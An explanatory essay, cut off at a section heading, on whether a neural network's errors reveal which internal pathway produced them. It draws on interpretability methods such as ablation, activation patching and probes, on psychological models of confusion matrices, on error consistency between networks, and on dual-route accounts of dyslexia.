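# Do a model's errors reveal which internal pathway it wrongly took?

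## What it means for a wrong answer to come from a wrong pathway

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an answer by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. It learns its rules through training, which adjusts the weights (the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another) until most answers on a large set of examples are correct. The errors that remain follow patterns. An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, mistakes a cat for a dog far more often than for a lorry. A confusion matrix records these patterns in a table with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. Each cell shows how often the classifier gave that answer to pictures of that class.

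A pathway is the set of internal components, with their connections, that carries an input's influence to the output. When the table shows a cat photograph classified as "dog", the picture may have activated the machinery for dogs instead of the machinery for cats. *Fine Tuning Method by using Knowledge Acquisition from Deep Belief Network* (2018) describes misclassified cats and dogs this way, saying that "the signal goes along the wrong path in the network". But a network can also call a cat a dog when its cat machinery worked well. The dog machinery may have produced an even larger number, or the last step of the calculation may favour "dog" whatever the picture. The question here is how far one can distinguish these cases from the errors alone, and when one has to look or intervene inside the network.

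Anyone repairing a model needs to know what caused its wrong answers, because a fix for one cause may not work for another. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested three small language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, asking each model every factual question six times. Each model got some questions wrong every time. It got others right every time, but answered some of these wrongly when the researchers changed the wording around the question. Adding an instruction to be entirely factual corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, depending on the model, the question set and the wording, but at most 3.2% of the errors on questions it had never got right. The study divided errors by whether the model held the answer, which is not quite the same as which pathway ran, but it does show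 that wrong answers that look alike from outside can respond differently to the same repair.

### From input to answer

An image classifier starts from the brightness values of the pixels. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple non-linear rule to them (setting negative values to zero, for instance) and passes the results on. In AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, early layers detected edges and deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount. By the end the picture has become a list of numbers *h*, the final representation. The readout then computes a raw score, or logit, for each class *k*:

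logit(*k*) = *w*(*k*) · *h* + *b*(*k*)

Here *w*(*k*) is the list of output weights for class *k*, and *b*(*k*) is its bias, which is the same for every picture. The model's answer is the class with the highest logit. Each class's probability is *e* raised to its logit, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. With two classes whose logits differ by *d*, the class with the higher logit gets probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

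*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures how wrong an answer is by the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other answers. The margin is negative when the model errs.

Most language models use a design called the transformer, as do many recent image classifiers, with image patches in place of words. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token's position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it.

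Attention heads and feed-forward neurons both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much to take from each earlier token and adds a transformed copy of what it finds there to the stream at the current position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up. A feed-forward neuron works within a single position. It adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by a factor whose size and sign depend on the stream's current contents. After the last layer, the readout turns the stream at the final position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the token with the highest logit or samples one from the resulting probabilities.

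Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum (apart from a rescaling step), so we can calculate how much a given head added to "Rome" and how much to "Paris". The shortest route runs from a token's starting numbers straight to the readout, skipping every layer. Elhage and colleagues found that this direct path tends to hold facts about which word follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a sentence about some other Barack, the path still raises "Obama", so other components have to add more to the right surname. The additions are not independent, because a later component's input includes what earlier ones added, so changing one can alter those that follow.

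### Circuits, ablation, patching and probes

Most networks keep no record of which pathway mattered for an answer, though mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through a few of many sub-networks, are a partial exception. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, a small part of the network that they propose as the computation behind one behaviour, and test it by disabling the rest. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) did this for single classes of image. For "zebra", they took pictures that the model classified correctly and made copies with the zebra painted out. They used the copies to switch off connections one at a time, and kept only those whose loss hurt the "zebra" answer. In one image transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the target class.

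Such class circuits can share connections. The circuits for two breeds of corgi had many more connections in common than either had with the circuit for "revolver", so a "cat path" and a "dog path" in a real network probably overlap a good deal. Different circuits can also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models for one copying task. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections but did the same job when swapped. Finding different circuits behind right and wrong answers is therefore not enough to show that different computations produced them.

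Ablation means disabling a component by setting its activity to zero or, less disruptively, to its average over many inputs. If the answer changes, the component mattered for that input.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces the activity with activity from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt, saves one component's activity, inserts it into the run on the Colosseum prompt and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any movement comes from information about the landmark, not from the language or the type of question.

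Copying a component's activity from a successful run into a failed one tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree, because spoiling one component changes nothing if another is enough by itself, and restoring one doesn't help if the model needs both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore counts evidence for a circuit as strong only when several interventions agree, including on new examples.

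A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as "cat or dog", from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), language models acting in a grid task chose the wrong action while a probe picked out the right one in 34.2% to 58.3% of the situations tested. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also discusses the risk that more complicated probes may compute something that the network never does.

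### Three explanations of an error

In a wrong-pathway error, the computation typical of the wrong answer ran and the one for the right answer largely did not. If this explains why a network misread a cat as a dog, its activity on that image should resemble its activity on ordinary dogs, and the components that respond to ordinary cats should be nearly inactive. Disabling the dog computation should then not produce a confident "cat", because little of the cat computation ran. Patching in activity from a clear photograph of a cat should restore the right answer.

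In a competition error, mechanisms for the right and the wrong answer both run, and the wrong one has more influence on the output. Disabling the wrong mechanism or amplifying the right one should then produce the right answer with some confidence. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Failure by Interference*. Seven language models, the largest with 7 billion weights, often closed nested brackets in computer code with the wrong number of parentheses. Multiplying the output of the most reliable components by a factor between 1.1 and 2 raised accuracy in some models from 0% to around 100%. This is hard to reconcile with a wrong-pathway account, because if the models had simply taken the wrong pathway, there would have been little correct signal to amplify.

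In a readout error, the internal representation favours the right answer but the readout produces a different one. Correcting the answer by changing only the output weights or biases is strong evidence of this kind of error. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives such evidence from networks that relied on spurious features, which are cues that accompany a class in the training images without defining it. Retraining only the last layer greatly reduced the influence of those cues. Finding "cat" in the final representation with a probe is weaker evidence, because the probe would also find "cat" there after a close competition.

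These types are idealized, and real errors can mix them. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) applied the same last-layer repair to a classifier of vehicles and animals trained on pictures that contained a perfectly reliable false cue. The repair raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a baseline network. Part of the fault was evidently in the readout, and some information about the objects had probably been lost earlier. Even before the repair, 96.83% of the network's answers were in the correct broad category, vehicle or animal, so the computation may have failed only in choosing among kinds of vehicle or animal.

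Traces of the right answer can also remain when a model makes an error, so the error may not reflect a clean switch of pathway. *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition* (2023) found that the representations of misclassified objects lay relatively near the boundary between classes and still somewhat resembled the pattern that the readout associates with the correct class.

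### One cat and three networks

In an invented example, three networks classify the same photograph of a cat as "cat" or "dog". In each, the dog logit is 0.4 higher than the cat logit, so the margin is −0.4 and the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.4)), or about 0.60. The logits arise in different ways in the three networks. For simplicity, removing a path sets its contribution to zero and changes nothing else.

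| Network | Cat path | Dog path | Dog bias | Original answer | Dog path removed | Cat path × 1.2 | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | dog, 0.60 | cat, 0.52 | dog, 0.59 | dog, 0.60 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0 | dog, 0.60 | cat, 0.95 | cat, 0.55 | dog, 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | dog, 0.60 | dog, 0.57 | dog, 0.58 | cat, 0.55 |

Whether a path "ran" depends on how its output compares with what it usually produces. Suppose that in network A, a clear picture of either animal produces about 0.5 on that animal's path. Then the dog path ran at its normal strength and the cat path hardly ran, so this is a wrong-pathway error. Removing the dog path does change the answer to "cat", but only at 0.52, which is close to chance. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about results like this, because any damage that makes a model's answers more equally likely shrinks the wrong answer's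 lead and can look like a recovery of the right one.

Network B made a competition error. Its cat path was already strong, and without the dog path the network answers "cat" at 0.95. Network C made a readout error. Its paths together favour "cat" by 0.2, but the bias outweighs them, so "dog" still scores higher when the dog path is removed.

Each network therefore needs a different repair. Strengthening the cat path by a fifth is enough in B, but even doubling it leaves "dog" ahead in A (0.5 against 0.2) and in C (0.7 against 0.6). Deleting the bias fixes C but has no effect on A or B. Network A needs training that makes its cat path respond to pictures of this kind. The outputs don't show which repair is needed, and collecting more errors may not help, because different internal processes can produce the same confusion matrix.

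*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) makes a similar split in real language models. It divides the margin at the final readout into support for the right answer and support for its strongest rival, and separates out a baseline linked to how common a token is. Removing that baseline rarely recovered the right answer. Raising support for the right answer to the level typical of successes recovered its first token in more than half of failures in most models. Pure cases like network C therefore seem to be uncommon there, at least where the bias is towards common words.

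The least realistic part of the example is the assumption that nothing else changes when a path is removed. Language models often contain backup components that become active when the main ones are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing the dog path in network A would leave "dog" with a score of 0.35 and "cat" with 0.1. The answer would stay "dog" with a probability of 0.56, almost exactly what network C gives, so an experimenter could mistake a wrong-pathway error for a readout error. Network B would still switch to "cat", but with a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.95.

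*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy: first disable the main components, then look for others whose removal matters more than it did before. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, this method ranked the known backup heads above other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method using only the intact model scored 0.665.

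## Theory: what a table of confusions can and cannot identify

Psychologists were collecting confusion matrices long before image classifiers were widely used. They show people letters, tones or faces, ask them to identify each one, and count how often each stimulus gets each answer. Since they usually can't observe the steps in between, they propose a model of how a stimulus leads to an answer and check whether the model reproduces the table. But quite different models sometimes reproduce the same table exactly.

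### Similarity, bias and distance

People may mistake one letter for another because the two look alike, or because they tend to give that answer whatever they see. This general tendency is response bias. Duncan Luce's choice model, from 1963, puts similarity and bias into one formula. When the stimulus is *i*, the probability of answer *j* is

P(*j* given *i*) = *b*(*j*) *s*(*i*,*j*) / sum over all *k* of *b*(*k*) *s*(*i*,*k*)

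Here *s*(*i*,*j*) is the similarity of stimuli *i* and *j*. It is symmetric, and the similarity of a stimulus to itself is 1. The bias towards answer *j* is *b*(*j*), and only the ratios between biases matter.

Suppose a classifier calls 20% of cats "dog" and 5% of dogs "cat", and we model these errors using the similarity of the two classes and the classifier's bias towards each label. To calculate the similarity, we multiply the two error rates, divide by the product of the two rates of correct answers, and take the square root: √(0.20 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.95)) ≈ 0.11. The biases cancel in this calculation. A similar calculation gives a bias towards "dog" 2.2 times as large as the bias towards "cat". This always works with two classes, because the model has two adjustable numbers, the similarity and the ratio of the biases, to match two error rates. A good fit is therefore no evidence for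 the model.

Luce's similarity choice model can fail to fit a table with three or more classes. With cats, dogs and wolves, for example, it requires that the rates at which cats are labelled "dog", dogs "wolf" and wolves "cat" have the same product as the rates at which cats are labelled "wolf", wolves "dog" and dogs "cat". This condition is part of quasi-symmetry. *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data* (De Soete, 1984) tested ten published matrices and found that some violated it systematically. One can still calculate a "similarity" and a "bias" for such a table, but their meaning is unclear.

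If each of a network's logits is the logarithm of a similarity plus the logarithm of a bias, then turning the logits into probabilities gives Luce's formula, and the output bias serves as the response bias. This holds for each picture separately, but a confusion matrix averages over many pictures of each class, each with its own logits, and the average need not follow the formula.

Luce's similarities are just numbers, one for each pair of stimuli. Roger Shepard proposed a law to explain them. Each stimulus has a position in a psychological space, and the probability of confusing two stimuli is proportional to *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between them. This factor is 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2018) reviews the evidence, which covers speech sounds, the sizes of circles, and colours (in pigeons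 as well as people).

Nobody can measure psychological distance directly, so Shepard inferred it from the confusions. He ranked the pairs from most to least confused and placed points in a space so that the distances followed the ranking as closely as possible. The ranking doesn't dictate the shape of the curve, so this is less circular than it sounds. Many data sets seem to follow *e*^(−*d*²) instead, which falls to 0.02 at distance 2. Chater and Vitányi think it plausible that this steeper curve appears when people have trouble telling the stimuli apart, and that Shepard's law holds when perception is not the limit. They also mention that people misremember complex shapes as simple ones more often than the reverse, although a distance is the same in both directions.

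A better test measures similarity in a separate task. In *On the prediction of confusion matrices from similarity judgments*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1979) made visual patterns from eight underwater sounds. Three observers rated how alike each pair of patterns looked, and a scaling procedure turned the ratings into positions in a three-dimensional space. The observers also identified the patterns one at a time, at lower contrast. The researchers converted the distances between positions into similarities with Shepard's exponential rule, put them into Luce's formula with all biases equal, and predicted the confusions well.

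The prediction depended partly on the data, because Getty and colleagues used the confusions to estimate how much weight each observer gave to each dimension. These weights changed when observers had to identify different subsets of the eight patterns, apparently in the direction that gave the most correct answers. The prediction also improved when the researchers added a fourth dimension, the waxing and waning of the sound, which had shown up only in other people's ratings. There were only three observers, one of them an author. But the experiment showed that one perceptual space can account for different tables if attention to its dimensions can change with the task.

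Getty's group also pointed out that a table can be lopsided without response bias. Suppose there is no bias, and the similarity is 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.5 for dog and wolf, and 0.1 for cat and wolf. Luce's formula then gives a 15% chance that a cat is called "dog" (0.2/1.3) but a 12% chance that a dog is called "cat" (0.2/1.7). The second chance is lower because dogs are also similar to wolves, so some errors that would otherwise be "cat" are "wolf" instead.

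### Several processes behind one table

James Townsend (1978) compared four models of how people identify things. In the all-or-none model, people either recognise the stimulus and answer correctly, or get no information from it and guess. In the other three, called choice models, the possible answers compete and there is no separate guessing stage. Townsend showed that all four models fit any single confusion matrix equally well if each error rate in it is the product of one number for the stimulus and one for the wrong answer.

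Suppose that a person recognises the letters A, B and C on 70%, 60% and 50% of trials, and otherwise guesses "A" half the time, "B" 30% of the time and "C" 20% of the time. When the letter is A, the person is right on 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 of trials, answers "B" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and "C" on 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The full table is:

| Letter shown | Answer "A" | Answer "B" | Answer "C" |
|---|---|---|---|
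| A | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

In Donald Broadbent's response bias model, each answer starts with a strength equal to its bias, and the stimulus multiplies the strength of the correct answer by some factor. Each answer's probability is its share of the total strength. The model includes no moment of recognition. If the biases are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the letter A multiplies the strength of "A" by 5.67, the strengths become 2.83, 0.3 and 0.2. Their total is 3.33, so the probabilities are 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06. A factor of 6 for both B and C gives the other two rows.

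So the person may be recognising A perfectly on 70% of trials and seeing nothing on the rest, or may be getting moderate evidence for "A" on every trial. In the all-or-none model, an error means that no useful pathway ran for the right answer, while in Broadbent's model it means that the right answer had some support but another answer had more. The table fits both models, and it also fits Luce's model with a similarity of about 0.17 for every pair and biases close to those above.

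A second table can help if conditions change in a known way. Suppose the experimenter pays more for correct "C" answers, which moves the biases to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and leaves perception as it was. The models now predict different rates of correct answers:

| Model | A correct | B correct | C correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, old biases | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| All-or-none, new biases | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
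| Broadbent, new biases | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Luce, new biases | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

A person who really recognises A on 70% of trials can't fall below 70% correct, however strong the bias against "A" becomes. Broadbent's model has no such floor. About a hundred presentations of A would distinguish 0.76 from 0.59, since the standard error would be about 0.05. The letter B doesn't help because its bias hasn't changed. The new table also can't separate Broadbent's model from Luce's, because the two models' predictions agree to two decimal places.

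The test depends on perception staying the same while the biases change. This is an assumption when the subjects are people, and paying them for "C" answers might well make them look harder for C. In a neural network, one can change the output biases and leave every other parameter unchanged.

Experiments with letters also refuted pure guessing in a simpler way. People confuse letters that look alike more often than letters that don't. For example, they mistake O for Q far more often than they mistake X for Q. A fixed preference for "Q" can't explain this difference, because if people who missed a letter were merely guessing, their wrong answers would come in the same proportions whichever letter they had missed. These results don't rule out more informed guessing, in which someone who has seen a round outline chooses among the round letters.

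Changing conditions can expose response bias in language models too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of multiple-choice questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might indicate that the questions need the same piece of knowledge. When Ali rotated the options so that each one appeared under different letters, the largest pattern, apart from the models' overall skill, followed the letter rather than the question. This preference among answer letters depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Anyone comparing a circuit's errors with those of the whole model, for instance on a task of completing a sentence with a name, needs a similar control for output bias.

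### Blurred perception or a shifted boundary

General recognition theory models how people identify things that vary in several ways at once, such as faces and sounds. It has two stages, perception and decision. Perception is noisy, so each time a person sees the same face, it lands at a slightly different point in a perceptual space, and over many trials the face produces a cloud of points. In the decision stage, boundaries divide the space into one region for each answer. An error occurs when a point lands in the wrong region, which can happen because the clouds overlap or because a boundary is badly placed.

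Soto, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory*, explain the theory with faces that are male or female and happy or sad. They distinguish three properties:

- Perceptual independence is about a single face. It holds if, over repeated showings, how happy the face looks is unrelated to how male it looks.
- Perceptual separability holds if a change of gender doesn't change how happy a face looks.
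- Decisional separability holds if the boundary between "happy" and "sad" is in the same place for men and women.

If people call women's faces "happy" more often than men's, perceptual separability may have failed, so that women's faces look happier to them, or decisional separability may have failed, so that they need less evidence before calling a woman happy. A psychologist would like to use the confusion matrix to tell which of these happened.

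In 2013 Noah Silbert and Robin Thomas proved that the table of confusions from the standard experiment generally can't show whether the decision boundaries are tilted. The experiment has four faces and four possible answers, so the table contains twelve independent numbers. A model whose boundaries run at right angles to the dimensions can already use all twelve to estimate two coordinates and one correlation for each face's cloud, which leaves none for estimating a tilt.

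For example, let *x* be how happy a face looks and *y* how male it looks. The happy man's values are centred at (1, 1) and the happy woman's at (1, −1), so they look equally happy on average. The noise in each dimension is independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers "happy" whenever *x* is greater than 0.5*y*, which is a stricter standard for male faces. The observer therefore calls the happy man happy 67% of the time and the happy woman happy 91%.

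We can describe the same observer with a new measure of happiness, *x*′ = *x* − 0.5*y*. The man's centre is at 0.5 on this measure and the woman's is at 1.5. The observer answers "happy" whenever *x*′ is greater than 0. The answers are the same as before, so the rates are still 67% and 91%. But the boundary is now the same for both genders, and the woman looks happier than the man. The noise in *x*′ and *y* now has a correlation of −0.45, so perceptual independence fails in this description.

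*Identifiability and testability in GRT with Individual Differences* (Silbert and Thomas, 2016) repeats the general proof, which works the same way for any pair of straight boundaries. The proof rotates the space until one boundary lines up with an axis, then shears it, as one might push a pack of cards sideways, until the other boundary lines up with the other axis. Both steps are reversible and leave every response probability unchanged, so any model with tilted boundaries has an equivalent model whose boundaries line up with the axes.

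The reverse isn't generally true, because most models in which perceptual separability fails have no twin in which it holds. The exception, called mean-shift integrality, is a regular shift of the clouds, as in the example. Silbert and Thomas covered this case in 2013 and published a clarification in 2014. They advise assuming decisional separability and treating any finding about perception as conditional on that assumption.

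In 2015, Fabian Soto and others proposed solving this problem by fitting one model to several people's tables at once. The model assumes "universal perception", meaning that everyone has the same clouds except for differences in overall noise and in how people divide their attention between the dimensions. Their boundaries may differ. If two people's boundaries tilt differently, no single rotation and shear can straighten both pairs, so the model can detect a failure of decisional separability.

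Silbert and Thomas replied in 2016 that one can apply a different rotation and shear to each person instead of using the same pair for everyone. This makes everyone's boundaries straight and people's clouds different, without changing the number of parameters or any of the predictions. So if the individual-differences model finds tilted boundaries, the data rule out the combination of straight boundaries and universal perception, but they don't show which of the two assumptions to give up.

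The reply seems mathematically right. The individual-differences model separates perception from decision if we assume universal perception, but the reason for assuming it has to come from outside the confusion data. Soto and colleagues still recommended the model in their 2017 tutorial as the only available way to separate the two in this kind of experiment.

If people rate happiness on a finer scale, the model needs several boundaries for each dimension, and Soto and others proved in 2015 that the problem remains as long as those boundaries are parallel. Finer ratings do resolve a smaller ambiguity between distance and noise. With only two answers per dimension, doubling both a cloud's distance from the boundary and its width leaves the error rate unchanged. Response times add information if points near a boundary take longer to classify, but the standard tests based on them show only that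 some kind of separability has failed.

### The same ambiguity in a network's last step

In a neural network, the final representation *h* corresponds roughly to perception and the readout to the decision. Write the output weights as a matrix *W* with one row for each class, so that the logits are *W h* plus the biases. For any invertible matrix *A*,

*W h* = (*W A*^(−1)) (*A h*)

A network with the representation *A h* and the readout *W A*^(−1) therefore gives the same logits for every picture as one with *h* and *W*. The logits don't determine the biases either, because adding a constant vector *c* to the representation and subtracting *W c* from the biases leaves the logits unchanged.

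Suppose *h* contains only two numbers, the activities of a cat unit and a dog unit. For one photograph of a cat, they are 1.0 and 0.6. The readout multiplies the cat unit by 1 and the dog unit by 2, so the logits are 1.0 and 1.2 and the network answers "dog". This looks like a readout error, because the cat unit is more active and the output weights reverse the order. Suppose we now double all the weights going into the dog unit and halve the weight coming out. The activities become 1.0 and 1.2, the output weights are both 1, and the network again answers "dog". The error now appears to be in the representation, because the dog unit is more active and the readout weights both units equally. We cannot tell the two networks apart by their outputs, whatever photographs we use.

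Unlike a psychologist, someone who has the network's weights can look at *h* and *W* separately. Comparing the raw activity of the two units is still a poor way to assign blame, since the example turns on nothing more than a change of units. A more useful question is whether a different readout, trained on the same representation, would classify the photograph correctly. The answer is the same for both networks, because any readout *V* that works on *h* has a counterpart *V A*^(−1) that works equally well on *A h*. This is why retraining the last layer is informative. (The training method can reintroduce a small difference if it penalises large weights.)

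In a network, a researcher can also freeze one representation and attach several readouts to it. This guarantees universal perception, which Soto and others had to assume in people, so any difference between the resulting confusion matrices comes from the readouts.

### Shared errors and shared difficulty

Confusion matrices from image networks have a lot of structure. In 2017 researchers trained an 18-layer network to recognise families of animals and grouped the families by how often the network confused them. The groups matched higher levels of biological classification, such as suborders and orders, although the training labels named only families. The researchers compared their method to psychologists' old practice of analysing slips of the tongue, and concluded that the network had learned more of the taxonomy than its training required.

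The errors show that the network treated related families as similar, but they are weaker evidence that it represents anything like a family tree. *Confusion Graph* (2017) reports that image networks confuse visually similar classes much more than dissimilar ones, and related animals tend to look alike. A network that compared only shapes and textures could therefore produce much the same groups. Dolphins and sharks would make a better test, because they look similar but are only distantly related. Predicting the confusions from paths recorded inside a network, which researchers have tried with image classifiers, would also provide better evidence about mechanism.

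A different use of errors is to compare two systems. If they work in the same way, one might expect them to fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with error consistency, which is the agreement between two systems about which items they get right and wrong, corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

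Two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 68% of pictures by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the observed figure is 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict. Unlike a confusion matrix, κ depends on which pictures each system got wrong but not on which wrong answers it gave.

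The most demanding test used pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks chose among sixteen categories, and the correct answer was the shape. κ was 0.331 between pairs of people, but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so the pictures it got wrong matched ResNet-50's far more closely than people's.

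Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. Two sorting programs can use different methods and always return the same list, so identical outputs can't prove identical methods. The claim that consistency is necessary also needs a qualification, because the errors of two systems that use the same method will overlap little if each has a lot of random noise of its own. Two people presumably see in much the same way, but their κ was only 0.331, so the networks' 0.07 should be compared with that figure.

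Differences in accuracy also limit κ. In one experiment, which used black silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%. At those rates, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 21% of the pictures, so κ can't exceed 0.56 even if people only fail where the networks do. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) examines this dependence and gives κ a more concrete meaning. When two classifiers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement.

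Klein's group also calculated confidence intervals, which earlier work had usually omitted. With 400 pictures and a true κ of 0.5, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an earlier benchmark. When they reanalysed that benchmark, with 52 networks and 17 kinds of image distortion, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the networks. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped its neighbours'. They advise using at least 1,000 pictures and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%.

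Even a precise κ may reflect the pictures more than the systems. *ImageNet*, the collection on which most of these networks were trained and tested, has many pictures that every network gets right and some that every network gets wrong. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) puts these at 46.0% and 11.5% of the validation pictures for the networks it examined, and wrong labels don't account for all the failures. Suppose two networks have nothing in common on the remaining 42.5%, where each is right half the time, independently of the other. Both have an accuracy of 67%, and they agree on 79% of all pictures when chance would give 56%. Their κ is therefore 0.52, which looks like evidence of a common strategy but comes entirely from the easy and impossible pictures.

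A picture may be "impossible" only for a certain kind of system, in which case a shared blind spot is itself something the networks have in common. The evidence for this differs between the two sets of pictures. People could predict with 81.4% accuracy which *ImageNet* pictures were trivial or impossible for the networks, so much of that difficulty seems to be visible in the pictures. On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, people and networks failed on different items, so the difficulty can't lie in the pictures alone. Networks trained on *ImageNet* rely heavily on texture and tend to fail together when the texture misleads them. They therefore use similar cues, but their internal computations could still differ. Leaving out the trivial and impossible pictures is a sensible first step in any such comparison, and *Trivial or impossible* found pronounced differences between networks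 only after doing so.

Language models also share specific wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong options. If two models were both wrong and chose at random, they would pick the same option a third of the time. One pair of Llama models picked the same wrong option 97% of the time. Their agreement comes from a common mechanism, or at least a common origin, because one model was built on a close relative of the other. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models.

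Sometimes the question explains a shared error better than a shared internal pathway does. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was an attractive one. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A badly chosen distractor could mislead models that work quite differently. To test this, one could replace the attractive option with a less attractive one and see whether the models' errors still coincide.

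Reading the models' internal activity doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of 15 models to judge whether claims were true. The probes' errors were at least as correlated between models (0.28) as the errors in the models' written answers (0.25).

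## Brain-damaged readers: errors used as evidence for separate routes

A confusion matrix only counts wrong answers. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking, have learned more from individual errors by predicting which wrong answer each possible mental route would give. They have developed this method furthest for reading aloud. Many words aren't pronounced the way they're spelled, so a particular mispronunciation can suggest which route the reader used.

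### Two routes from print to speech

In the dual-route model, which Max Coltheart and colleagues turned into a computer model in 2001, a reader first identifies the letters and their order, and then two routes work on them in parallel. The lexical route finds the whole word in a store of known spellings, the orthographic input lexicon, and from there its pronunciation in a second store, the phonological output lexicon. A branch leads from the spelling store to the word's meaning. The sublexical route looks nothing up, but converts letters and groups of letters to sounds by rule. Each route would give these answers if it worked alone:

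| Written word | Lexical route alone | Sublexical route alone |
|---|---|---|
| mint (regular) | "mint" | "mint" |
| yacht (irregular) | "yacht" | "ya-ch-t" |
| lerm (invented) | nothing stored | "lerm" |

People who have lost the lexical route should therefore regularise irregular words, pronouncing them by the rules. Psychologists call this surface dyslexia. People who have lost the sublexical route should read familiar words well but fail on invented ones, which is called phonological dyslexia. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* cites an extreme case of each. One patient, KT, read every regular and invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones.

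KT and WB have opposite impairments, which form a double dissociation. KT's impairment alone would prove little, because irregular words might simply be harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking, although both use the same knee. WB's opposite pattern rules out the explanation that irregular words are just harder. Regularisations are more useful evidence of which route ran, because "ya-ch-t" is the answer that a particular route would give, while no response to "lerm" only indicates that something is missing.

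Deep dyslexia is more puzzling. Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993) gives examples from a patient called DE, who read "night" as "sleep" (a semantic error) and "scandal" as "sandals" (a visual error). Some errors are both visual and semantic, such as reading "shirt" as "skirt". Another patient, GR, read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". People with deep dyslexia cannot sound out invented words, and they usually find abstract words harder to read than concrete ones.

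On the dual-route account, these patients have lost the sublexical route and read through meaning, and the step from meaning to spoken word is imprecise. This explains reading "night" as "sleep" quite well, but not why nearly all patients who make semantic errors also make visual ones. Coltheart himself, writing with Karalyn Patterson and John Marshall in 1987, argued that the standard box-and-arrow diagrams didn't explain why the two kinds of error occur together.

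### Words that sound out as other words

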